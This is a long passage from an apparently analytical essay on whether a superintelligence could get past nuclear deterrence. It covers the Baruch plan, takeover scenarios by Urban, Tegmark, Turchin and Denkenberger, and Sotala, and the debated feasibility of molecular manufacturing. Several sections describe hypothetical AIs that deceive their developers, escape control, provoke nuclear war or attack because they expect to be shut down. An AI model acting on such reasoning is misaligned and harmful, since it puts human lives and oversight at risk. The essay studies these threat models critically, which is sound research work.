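The United States tried a version of the peaceful course. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

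The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before arranging controls. Each side's plan left the other with the greater risk. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs during the transition while inspectors examined Soviet territory, whereas the Soviet plan would have required it to give them up before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

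Voting was another obstacle. SteveG, a participant in the discussion KatjaGrace hosted, pointed out that the communist countries were a minority in the United Nations and would have lost most votes. Bostrom gave the same explanation for Stalin's refusal. SteveG thought governments could learn from the plan's failure and test a similar framework for AI while there was still time, perhaps beginning with rules for military drones.

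The timing of the offer also limited what it could achieve. The United States had about nine bombs when Baruch spoke, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. A country that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept permanent inferiority in return for its rival giving up a temporary advantage. For the bargain to work, the leader would need either a lead its rivals had no hope of closing or terms they preferred to an arms race. Stalin might have refused any terms that let foreign inspectors into the country.

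### How the monopoly ended

Spies helped shorten the monopoly. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a recollection by the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky. He recalled that after the war, the department handling atomic espionage had about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them from classified American documents. The reports covered reactor design, uranium separation and bomb testing.

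The American atomic monopoly ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency told the president that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how American and British weather planes fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive samples after the explosion. Some senior officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw further evidence.

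Writers at the Modern War Institute think a superintelligence would be harder to detect than an atomic explosion, because it would leave nothing like the radioactive debris that air filters can collect. If so, the leading country might not know when its rivals had caught up, or even when it had gained a decisive lead itself. This would make it risky to plan an attack around the few months or years that a monopoly was expected to last.

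The United States spent most of its atomic monopoly turning a few laboratory-built bombs into an arsenal, and production had only just become efficient when the Soviet Union caught up. A country that hopes to use a temporary lead in a new weapon has to build an arsenal before the lead runs out.

### No nuclear arsenal to overcome

A more basic limit to the comparison is that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until August 1949, so the monopoly years cannot show how a new technology would overcome a nuclear arsenal. American planners had to destroy cities and factories, which are large and do not move, rather than find hidden missiles or submarines. They still doubted that destroying these targets would be enough.

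The American monopoly could count for or against the novel-weapon assumption. A skeptic can point out that the United States lacked the means to accomplish even an easier task than a future attacker would face. Someone who accepts the assumption can reply that the main difficulty was a shortage of bombs and aircraft, which a superintelligence with better weapons and faster production would not have. Both arguments are reasonable, and the events of 1945 to 1949 cannot settle the matter.

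The early 1950s are a closer parallel, and Bostrom's phrase about the time after the monopoly covers them. The Soviet Union then had a small arsenal, while the official count of American weapons rose from 299 in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953 and 2,422 in 1955. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that many American officials in these years feared their advantage would soon disappear and took the idea of preventive war more seriously than earlier accounts had suggested. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower chose preventive war. The United States no longer had a shortage of bombs, but it would still have had to find the Soviet bombs and bombers before they could reach Western Europe.

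A self-copying machine would help most with the shortages that held the United States back in 1947. It would not automatically solve the problem Harmon's committee faced in 1949, which was that bombs were available to attack the Soviet atomic program but there was too little information to choose the targets. Gubrud's tiny sensors might supply that information, but only if someone could build them and get them to the right places.

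## Repetition and first doubts, 2015 to 2019

Bostrom's takeover scenario reached a large popular audience within months of his book. In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay about superintelligence, based largely on Bostrom, on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until that year, thought that many of the details needed correcting, but that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a decade earlier (*A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended the posts to newcomers, and Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called them "a perfect primer for the layperson."

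### The popular version

Urban tells the story of Turry, an AI that a small company builds to handwrite advertising notes. Turry secretly becomes superintelligent and persuades the company to connect it to the internet for an hour. In that time it hacks into servers and banks, tricks hundreds of people into running errands, and gets laboratories to synthesize DNA that assembles itself into self-copying nanobots. A month later there are thousands of nanobots on every square millimeter of the Earth. They all release poison gas at once, killing everyone by the end of the day.

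Urban's story combines Yudkowsky's mail-order route to molecular manufacturing with the simultaneous strike that Bostrom had imagined. Urban warned that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, but he developed the story in far more detail than the warning.

His figures do not fit together well. Elsewhere in the essay, he assumes that a nanobot contains about a million carbon atoms. A thousand of these on every square millimeter would weigh about 20 billionths of a gram per square meter, or ten metric tons for the whole planet. Ten tons of nanobots could not hold enough gas to kill everyone. Turry would need much larger nanobots, and would then have to find the material to build them, as in Bostrom's version.

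In Wait But Why, Urban also describes "gray goo," nanobots that turn all living matter into copies of themselves. With one doubling every 100 seconds, a single nanobot would need about 130 doublings, or roughly three and a half hours, to do this. He adds that terrorists who first spread a few trillion nanobots around the world could do it in 90 minutes, but at his doubling rate it would take nearly two and a half hours. After the essay appeared, Drexler wrote to him that this scare story "belongs with the zombies."

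Urban discusses nuclear weapons in a different part of the essay, where he explains Bostrom's comparison of inventions to marbles drawn from an urn. A black marble is an invention that destroys humanity. Urban writes that nuclear weapons were not black but came close, and that terrorists would have used them long ago if they had been easy to make. He does not ask whether nuclear weapons could restrain a superintelligence.

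He does give a general reason to think that nothing could. Anything people can do is "a joke" to a superintelligence, he writes, so we have to assume that it would invent technologies far beyond molecular manufacturing. He compares people who hope to unplug it to a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding its web. The comparison works for the power supply, since a superintelligence might find sources of electricity nobody had thought of, but it works less well for weapons. A venomous spider can kill a person despite being vastly less intelligent, and a nuclear explosion would destroy any of a superintelligence's computers within range, however clever it was.

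Urban was also more confident than Bostrom about how long a lead has to be. He wrote that Bostrom and many others believed that, in a fast takeoff, a lead of a few days would let the first superintelligence permanently suppress all its competitors. In his book, Bostrom had said this depended on how fast research was going and whether spying and copying had sped up too.

A few months later, Bostrom discussed nanotechnology with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that also reviewed the prospects for molecular manufacturing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), he saw three dangers. Better computers could speed up the development of AI, new weapons could lead to an arms race, and someone could deliberately release machines that copy themselves in the wild. He worried most about the last two and thought faster progress in nanotechnology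 would probably increase the risk to humanity's survival.

Bostrom therefore still took molecular manufacturing seriously in 2015. But in the interview he treated it mainly as a danger in itself, and his concern about arms races was closer to Gubrud's than to Urban's. Nuclear deterrence does not appear in the notes.

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), begins with a popular story about a different kind of takeover. A group called the Omega Team secretly builds an AI named Prometheus, which earns money from online work and then from films. The team uses the profits to found technology companies and news channels, through which it gradually gains political influence until it effectively runs the world. Readers can find this plausible without believing in self-copying machines, because the team gets its power through money and persuasion. Later chapters consider what might happen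 if Prometheus escaped the team's control.

### An AI that has to fight

In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger made the clearest claim of the period about new weapons and nuclear arsenals in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They argued that almost any AI with large ambitions would need military power because, whatever its ultimate goal, it would have rivals who could stop it, including its own developers, national governments and other AI projects.

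They wrote that people often imagine a superintelligence with nanotechnology facing governments that still have twentieth-century weapons. In that case, they thought, the AI could use "clouds of nanobots to disarm nuclear weapons." This might look peaceful to outsiders, but the country that lost its weapons would regard it as an act of war.

This is the novel-weapon assumption applied directly to nuclear arsenals, and it resembles the tiny sabotage devices that Gubrud described in 1997. Turchin and Denkenberger did not explain how the nanobots would find submarines at sea, or how many weapons the attack could miss and still succeed. They also doubted the premise, because governments were acquiring cyber weapons and AI of their own and the first superintelligence might not be far ahead of them. They expected a more violent conflict if the gap was small.

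Their reasoning makes the novel-weapon assumption look almost optimistic. They wrote that an AI with its own nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone, because it could disable whatever threatened it. A weaker AI that was short of time would have to use cruder methods, and might release a fairly simple biological weapon or provoke a nuclear war between countries to get rid of possible rivals. The threat of retaliation would not deter the AI, because the countries would retaliate against each other.

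Turchin and Denkenberger added that the AI would need its own source of energy and a safe location to survive such a war. That is demanding, because an AI too primitive to make advanced weapons would probably still depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. If it cared about its own survival, it would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war until it no longer needed people, and by then it might have better weapons.

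They also questioned whether there would be only one superintelligence. They calculated that if a thousand teams each succeeded at a random time within the same year, the second would succeed about eight hours after the first. (This is close to the average gap. The median would be about six hours.) They acknowledged that most AI teams were not trying to build general intelligence. With only ten serious teams, the average gap would be about a month.

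Turchin and Denkenberger thought that several superintelligences might settle into a cold war. Each could build weapons to strengthen its bargaining position, and mutual fear might keep the peace for a while, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. They did not think this would be very safe, because the original Cold War had many close calls. Two machines might also each commit to destroying the world under certain conditions, and avoiding one machine's conditions could mean meeting the other's.

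They thought an AI was most likely to win if its owners helped it. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, while one that worked with an army would have protection and resources. In that case the attacker would again be a state, at least at first, so the threat of retaliation would still matter.

The two used more sweeping terms in a draft of their *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which describes AI as "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons." It is hard to know what this means, since there is no measure of an AI's power comparable to a bomb's yield in megatons.

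### Catastrophe without world domination

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, contributed a chapter to the same 2018 book as Turchin and Denkenberger. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he argued that writers had set the threshold too high by concentrating on decisive strategic advantage, and he proposed a lower one, "major strategic advantage." An AI has this when its technological and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, by which he meant a risk that could cause ten million deaths or more.

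An AI could reach this level without being able to defeat a nuclear power. If it could start a severe pandemic or shut down the infrastructure that supplies food and water, it would not matter that the submarines were still at sea. Sotala also pointed out that the more a country depends on vulnerable computer networks, the less capable an AI has to be to cause a disaster.

Sotala argued that an AI might act before it was sure of winning, for example because it expected its developers to shut it down or a rival AI to overtake it. An AI that could kill ten million people but could not rule the world might therefore still have a reason to attack. It would compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting, as governments do in a crisis.

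Given Sotala's distinction, the argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on new weapons. Several nuclear powers can already kill ten million people, but none of them can dictate to the others. An AI with a major strategic advantage would be in a similar position. It could perhaps threaten a catastrophe to get what it wanted, but people who knew where its computers were could threaten it in return. The argument that an AI would permanently control the world still depends on new weapons, because anyone who makes it has to explain what would happen to the nuclear arsenals.

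### When striking first looks safe

Other writers were more concerned with what states might do to each other. In 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, took up the subject in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They thought advanced molecular manufacturing was still decades away. Like Treder and Vandermolen, they expected it to be much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

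They thought people would be able to design and simulate such machines well before building any. In principle, this would give countries time to agree on a defensive system that detected and stopped attacks, publish the design, and all switch it on at the same moment. The authors called the goal "mutually assured survival."

But a country could use the same period to design weapons. Once it could build them, it could attack immediately, before its rivals had any defense. This would create the kind of crisis Gubrud had worried about, in which even a government that did not want a war might attack out of fear. Peterson and colleagues called this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and wrote that they saw no simple answer to it.

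A hypothetical case shows how the trap depends on retaliation. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer as 0 if there is peace and 100 if a rival attacks first. If it would suffer a harm of 20 by attacking first, because some retaliation would get through, then attacking is better than waiting whenever it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 20 percent. If a new weapon reduced that harm to 2, any chance above 2 percent would be enough. But if retaliation were certain to be devastating, so that the harm from attacking first was also 100, the government would gain nothing by attacking, however likely it thought a rival attack was.

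Bostrom examined the same danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis, as quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

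One of Bostrom's examples is a technology so easy to use that a small group could destroy a city with it. Another, which he called "safe first strike," is about powerful states. He imagined a Cold War in which it was much easier to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Both superpowers would then have faced the Hobbesian trap.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had asked whether a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button would be tempted to do it. In 2019 he considered what would happen if more than one country had such a button. The danger no longer depends on one side having an enormous lead, and it does not require superintelligence. It does require a reliable way to destroy a nuclear arsenal, and Bostrom imagined a history in which one existed.

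It is harder to say whether a real technology could have this effect. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the answer depends on more than the laws of nature. A molecule that would cause a pandemic in one population might be harmless in another whose immune systems could deal with it. Similarly, a new sensor might be disastrous for a country with four missile submarines but only a nuisance for one that also had hidden launchers on land.

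Nielsen also gave reasons to take unknown weapons seriously. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, yet he was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen added that dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand a subject well enough to know where to look. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this than people are, though it would face the same physical limits.

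### The missing opponent

Drexler, whose work on molecular manufacturing had supplied much of the original argument, became one of the critics of the idea that a single AI would take over the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI would probably develop as a large collection of services. One system might design proteins, another write software, and others help develop new services. Together, they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including improving AI, without any one system having its own plans for the world.

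Drexler also distinguished ability from power. A system could be far better than people at designing weapons or planning operations and still have no weapons or forces. It would have to prepare before it could take control of the world, and the usual scenarios, such as Bostrom's, which includes a phase of covert preparation, assume that it can do so without effective opposition. Drexler thought that people who already had very capable AI services could use them to watch for such preparations and build defenses.

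For nuclear weapons, this would mean that one side used AI to find submarines while the other used it to hide them. The outcome would depend on whether finding or hiding is easier at a given level of technology, not simply on which side had an AI.

The argument is weaker if governments are slow to use their AI for defense, because the opposition would then not exist in practice. It is also weaker if the collection of services does not last. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that the writer Gwern had argued in 2016 that AI tools would tend to turn into independent agents. Drexler's picture is also less reassuring about governments than about rogue machines, because a state could use obedient AI services to attack another state.

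The Foresight authors had proposed something similar in 2017. They agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was both more likely and more dangerous than a gradual one. But they argued that if people could give the first superintelligence the right goals, they should also be able to release many AI systems at once, with different owners and purposes, that would keep each other in check. They compared this to the separation of powers in the American constitution.

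Peterson and colleagues also described a limit on what intelligence can do. Programmers have mathematically proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, no attacker can break into the system through a flaw in that code, however intelligent it is. Those assumptions might not hold, because the chip might contain a hidden back door or the attacker might persuade someone to let it in. Peterson and colleagues also thought that most companies would reject secure software if it made their products even 3 percent more expensive to run.

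Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, questioned the older arguments more broadly. In *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, a talk at a conference in London in 2018, he accepted that AI was likely to be very important, but he thought people had examined the case for catastrophe much less carefully than its importance deserved. The best-known versions, by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, relied on a sudden jump in the abilities of one system, and many people who still worried about AI no longer found this likely. They had other reasons for concern, but few had written them down in detail.

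Garfinkel's criticism applies equally to new weapons. Without a sudden jump, there is no moment when one AI can arm itself while everyone else is still unprepared. However, he showed only that the case was incomplete, so its conclusion could still be true.

### Finding the weapons that already exist

Meanwhile, researchers who studied AI and international politics were asking the more practical question of whether AI could make existing nuclear forces easier to attack. Allan Dafoe, who led work on AI governance at the same institute, suggested in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) that AI, together with autonomous sensors, might help countries find and destroy launchers that had previously been safe. He also listed great-power war, possibly nuclear, among the main ways advanced AI could lead to an extreme catastrophe.

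In this scenario, nobody needs to invent a new weapon, and nuclear arsenals remain the most dangerous thing in the world. The approach resembles that of Lieber and Press, who had described the effect of better guidance and sensors a year earlier.

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn brought nuclear specialists and AI researchers together for workshops at RAND. Their report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), looks ahead to 2040 and deals mostly with AI well short of superintelligence. The participants discussed systems that could track mobile missile launchers and others that could advise leaders during a crisis. They disagreed about how well such systems would work, since an enemy might fool them with decoys or false data.

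Geist and Lohn emphasized that an AI might cause trouble even if it didn't work. If a government believed, rightly or wrongly, that its rival could find its mobile missiles, it might put them on higher alert or plan to use them earlier. But AI that gave each side a better picture of what the other was doing could reduce the risk of a war by mistake.

Participants could accept this point whether they expected little or a great deal from AI, because it is about what governments fear. It also means that the novel-weapon assumption could do harm even if it is wrong. A country that expected a rival's superintelligence to make its own arsenal useless might act while the arsenal still worked.

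### How common the assumption was

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that authors typically assumed the first superintelligence would be "infinitely stronger" than any rival, citing Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book. Both works describe an AI that wins without a fight, but Yudkowsky called his route speculative and Bostrom presented his as an illustration. People who knew Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ideas from a summary such as Urban's would have seen few of these qualifications.

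The novel-weapon assumption combines two claims. The first is that a superintelligence would invent powerful new technology. Nearly everyone who wrote about superintelligence in these years believed this, including Drexler, who thought AI services would do it. The second is that the new technology would protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Turchin and Denkenberger stated this openly, but only for an AI with nanotechnology, and they doubted that the AI would have such a large lead. Urban implied it without mentioning retaliation. Tegmark's team took over by other means, and Sotala's catastrophe did not require a takeover.

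These writers are not a representative sample, so their views do not show what share of people in the field held the second claim. It is also hard to interpret why some writers left out nuclear weapons. They may have assumed that a superintelligence would easily defeat such weapons, or that the weapons were irrelevant because the AI would remain hidden until it was too late. Others may not have considered the question. Turchin and Denkenberger complained that writers on AI safety had made little use of the large literature on nuclear deterrence, which suggests that this last explanation was common.

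## Whether molecular manufacturing can be built

Gubrud, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Urban all gave molecular manufacturing a large part in their scenarios, but none of them tried to prove that it would work. The main technical case for it is Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers have since had more than 30 years to criticize the design and test small parts of it.

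### Drexler's design

*Nanosystems* is more cautious than *Engines of Creation*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that his first book looked for the limits of what might ever be possible, while *Nanosystems* argued for a smaller range of materials and products.

The design is for a desktop nanofactory that would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and silicon. Tiny conveyors, motors and gearboxes would carry these molecules to exact positions and bring them together so that they reacted. Larger devices would then join the resulting parts into bigger ones, until the factory had made something a person could pick up.

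Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so the product depends on which molecules tend to react. In Drexler's factory, machinery would determine which molecules met and where, which he called positional control.

Positional control requires stiff parts, because everything vibrates at room temperature. If a springy support holds a part in place, the typical size of the vibration in any one direction is

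*σ* = √(*kT*/*s*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the support. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, *σ* is about 0.02 nanometers at room temperature, and the part would be more than 0.1 nanometers out of place less than once in a million tries. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per meter, *σ* is about 0.2 nanometers, which is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond, and the part would be more than 0.1 nanometers out of place more often than not.

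This is why Drexler and his followers preferred diamond and similar materials, which they call diamondoid. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who tried to develop the idea, describes in *What is a Nanofactory?* a factory that would turn natural gas, propane or acetylene into diamondoid products. It would also need electricity and cooling.

The speed comes from small size. At one meter per second, an arm one meter long can cross its own length once a second, and an arm a millionth as long can do so a million times a second. In the 2015 interview, Drexler gave the example of a conveyor that carries parts one nanometer apart at 10 centimeters per second, which could feed about 100 million reactions per second.

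Open Philanthropy listed the main performance figures from *Nanosystems* in its 2015 review of the subject:

- Machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers.
- Each device would perform more than a million operations per second.
- A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.
- A production system would double its own equipment in less than 10,000 seconds.
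- Materials would have tensile strengths above 50 billion pascals, many times that of strong steel.

These figures are consistent with each other. A device that adds a million atoms per second would add ten billion in 10,000 seconds. The factory could therefore double in that time if it had one working device for every ten billion atoms in it, including those in the motors, conveyors and computers. That allowance seems generous, since in 1986 Drexler had assumed only a billion atoms for his whole assembler. But the arithmetic does not show whether real devices would work at that speed without jamming, breaking or making the wrong bonds.

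### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of carbon molecules called fullerenes. Smalley made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that a machine has to control several atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and there is no room for enough fingers because they are also made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and fail to come off. The Foresight Institute, which took Drexler's side, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers."

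Drexler answered in an open letter. The two men's further letters appeared in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, in which bonds to neighboring atoms are enough to hold each atom. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

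Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in it. Living things make an enormous variety of substances, but not steel, aluminum or crystals of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would do the work that water does in a cell, and chemical groups next to the reacting molecules could reproduce some of its other effects. Controlling position would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to build.

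In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the desired one. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably were anything but "a very, very short list."

Smalley's first objections were weak, because ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build useful things. His last objection was stronger, but it was about how many reactions would work, which neither he nor Drexler could settle in a letter. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

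### What theory could not predict

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. The council concluded in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of American nanotechnology programs, that the method was clearly feasible, since industry already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The council then considered the harder question of whether factories could build complicated objects from molecules.

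One difficulty is that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious fault grows with the number of parts. If a machine has a billion atoms and one in a million is misplaced, it contains about a thousand mistakes. Even with an error rate of one in a billion, the chance of a perfect copy would be only 37 percent. Cells and ordinary factories deal with this by checking, sorting and purifying their parts. Drexler's designs would include spare components so that a machine with some faults could still work.

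The National Research Council committee wrote that a practical system for making large objects would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. Drexler and others had offered technical arguments that such a system was possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee did not identify specific flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to future factories. The committee concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time."

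The committee also recommended funding experiments to test the theory, although its assessment is sometimes taken as a polite rejection. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasized that recommendation.

The finding also bears on Gubrud's fear that a rival could fall hopelessly behind in an hour. He assumed a doubling time of about 15 minutes, which nobody could confirm or rule out.

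The British Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy thought this criticism might apply mainly to the free-moving assemblers of Drexler's first book, because the Royal Society wrote little on the subject and did not clearly distinguish the two designs.

### Moving single atoms

Scientists can already put single atoms where they want them using a scanning probe microscope, which moves an extremely sharp tip over a surface and can push, pull or pick up atoms. In an early example, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials with xenon atoms on a metal surface. Atoms placed this way are weakly attached, so they stay put only at very low temperatures.

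Diamond-like products need stronger bonds. In *Mechanical Vertical Manipulation of Selected Single Atoms by Soft Nanoindentation* (2003), Oyabu, Custance and colleagues pressed the tip gently against a chosen atom on a silicon surface, at about 78 kelvins (−195°C), until the atom came out of its place. They could also put a silicon atom into an empty place. They used only mechanical force, which is how Drexler's machines would work.

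Five years later, a Japanese group did something similar at room temperature. Abe and Sugimoto, in *"Atomic Pen" Performed with Force Microscopy*, explain that the group noticed the microscope's tip sometimes swapped atoms with the surface by accident, and learned to control the swaps. They covered silicon with a single layer of tin atoms, positioned the tip over a chosen atom with an accuracy of about 0.01 nanometers, and brought it closer until a silicon atom from the tip changed places with the tin atom. They repeated this atom by atom to write "Si," the chemical symbol for silicon.

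This was impressive, but far from manufacturing. The group worked in an extremely good vacuum and took pictures of the surface between steps. They also replaced atoms within an existing flat layer, whereas a factory would have to build new layers on top of each other.

Both speeds that Drexler gave are far higher than a microscope's. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. The table compares his speeds with that of a microscope placing one atom per second, which is a generous assumption, and counts each operation as adding one atom.

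| Atoms placed per second by each device | Time for one device to make a gram | Devices needed to make a gram in 10,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fast microscope) | 1.6 million billion years | 5 billion billion |
| 1 million (*Nanosystems*) | 1.6 billion years | 5 trillion |
| 100 million (Drexler's 2015 example) | 16 million years | 50 billion |

A single device, even a very fast one, is useless for making large objects. Molecular manufacturing therefore needs trillions of devices, and in practice only other devices could build that many. A microscope could perhaps build the first one. But if that device had a billion atoms, placing them at one per second would take about 32 years, and the microscope would have to make almost no mistakes.

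### The attempt to work with diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to find a practical way to build a diamondoid factory. The most detailed account of what happened is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, the pen name of a physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale. The title uses a phrase of Yudkowsky's that titotal traced to a 2021 tweet. Yudkowsky imagined tiny diamondoid machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in the air, spread on the wind, enter people's blood and attack everyone at a set time.

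titotal looked closely at one of the collaboration's computer studies. It was about a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The first half of this works well, because the pair bonds readily to the diamond. But the pair is then attached to both the surface and the tool, and when the tool pulls away, it takes less energy to pull the carbon back off the diamond than to leave it behind. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time.

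This is very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, with numbers added. The collaboration responded as Drexler had suggested, by looking for other conditions and tools. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation. titotal found this surprising but did not claim to be able to refute it. The difference in success rate matters a great deal, because a tool that works one time in five has only about one chance in ten million of placing ten pairs in a row.

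The simulations also showed that two loaded tools could stick together and that a tool could pick up stray hydrogen atoms and become useless. Engineers might avoid both problems by keeping the tools apart, but that would be harder in a factory with trillions of them.

Pulling each tool away would take about 5 electronvolts, somewhat more than breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms. If the factory recovered none of this energy, it would use about two kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle, to make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds. Making a million metric tons in the same time would take about two trillion watts, more than half of the world's average electricity generation. A desktop factory would still be practical if it wasted some of this energy, but the sudden military buildup that Gubrud feared probably would not be.

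The collaboration had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic. Moriarty told titotal that his team had worked on diamond for about ten months and got only a few poor images of its surface. When the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample to repair it and then bring it back. Because they could not see the surface properly, they could not have told whether they had placed any atoms on it. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and learned to flip a pair of atoms back and forth.

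The team got stuck before the first step for a reason that the simulations had not predicted, which suggests that diamondoid machinery is hard to develop. Ten months of work by one team is little evidence that it is impossible. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

The optimists' forecasts have also done badly. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The collaboration planned to assemble products in bulk by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030, although it never got the funding it wanted. titotal guessed that at the current pace the technology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived.

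Drexler was more careful in 2015. He did not expect nanofactories within ten years, but thought a well-organized, focused project might build them in that time. Those ten years have passed, but no such project is known to have started, so that possibility remains untested. However, a LessWrong reader of titotal's essay, posted there as *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, reported that two or three private companies were still pursuing the technology.

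### The protein route

Drexler preferred to start with molecules such as proteins and DNA, which can already assemble themselves into complicated shapes in water, rather than with diamond. Richard Jones, a physicist otherwise skeptical of Drexler's ideas, told Open Philanthropy that he also found this route more promising, whereas Moriarty preferred scanning probes.

In the 2015 interview, Drexler described a kind of microscopic 3D printer as an early step. Light-controlled motors would move its head about a nanometer at a time. The head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the surrounding liquid would attach there, so the head would not have to pick them up and place them. The printer would be too floppy to place small molecules exactly, but it could build slightly stiffer machines, which could build stiffer ones still. Eventually the machines would work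 without the liquid.

Drexler said that soft machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while hard machines are easy to design but nobody can make them yet. He had not written much about how to get from soft machines to hard ones, and Jones doubted that step. titotal raised a similar problem, arguing that a protein machine might build a diamond-placing tool, but the tool would still stick to its neighbors.

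Part of the protein route, which Yudkowsky described in 2008, has become much easier. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Other researchers use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on these two problems.

| Step in Yudkowsky's chain | How far people have got |
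|---|---|
| Predict the shape of a protein | Largely solved since 2020, though not for every protein or for all the ways proteins move |
| Design proteins with useful shapes | Often possible, but researchers still have to test the designs |
| Order the molecules and have someone mix them | Commercial laboratories make DNA and proteins to order |
| Make a machine that builds many kinds of object on instruction | Ribosomes do this for proteins, but nobody is known to have built a general-purpose version |
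| Use it to build stiff machines that are not made of protein | Not demonstrated |
| Have those machines copy themselves in large numbers | Not demonstrated |

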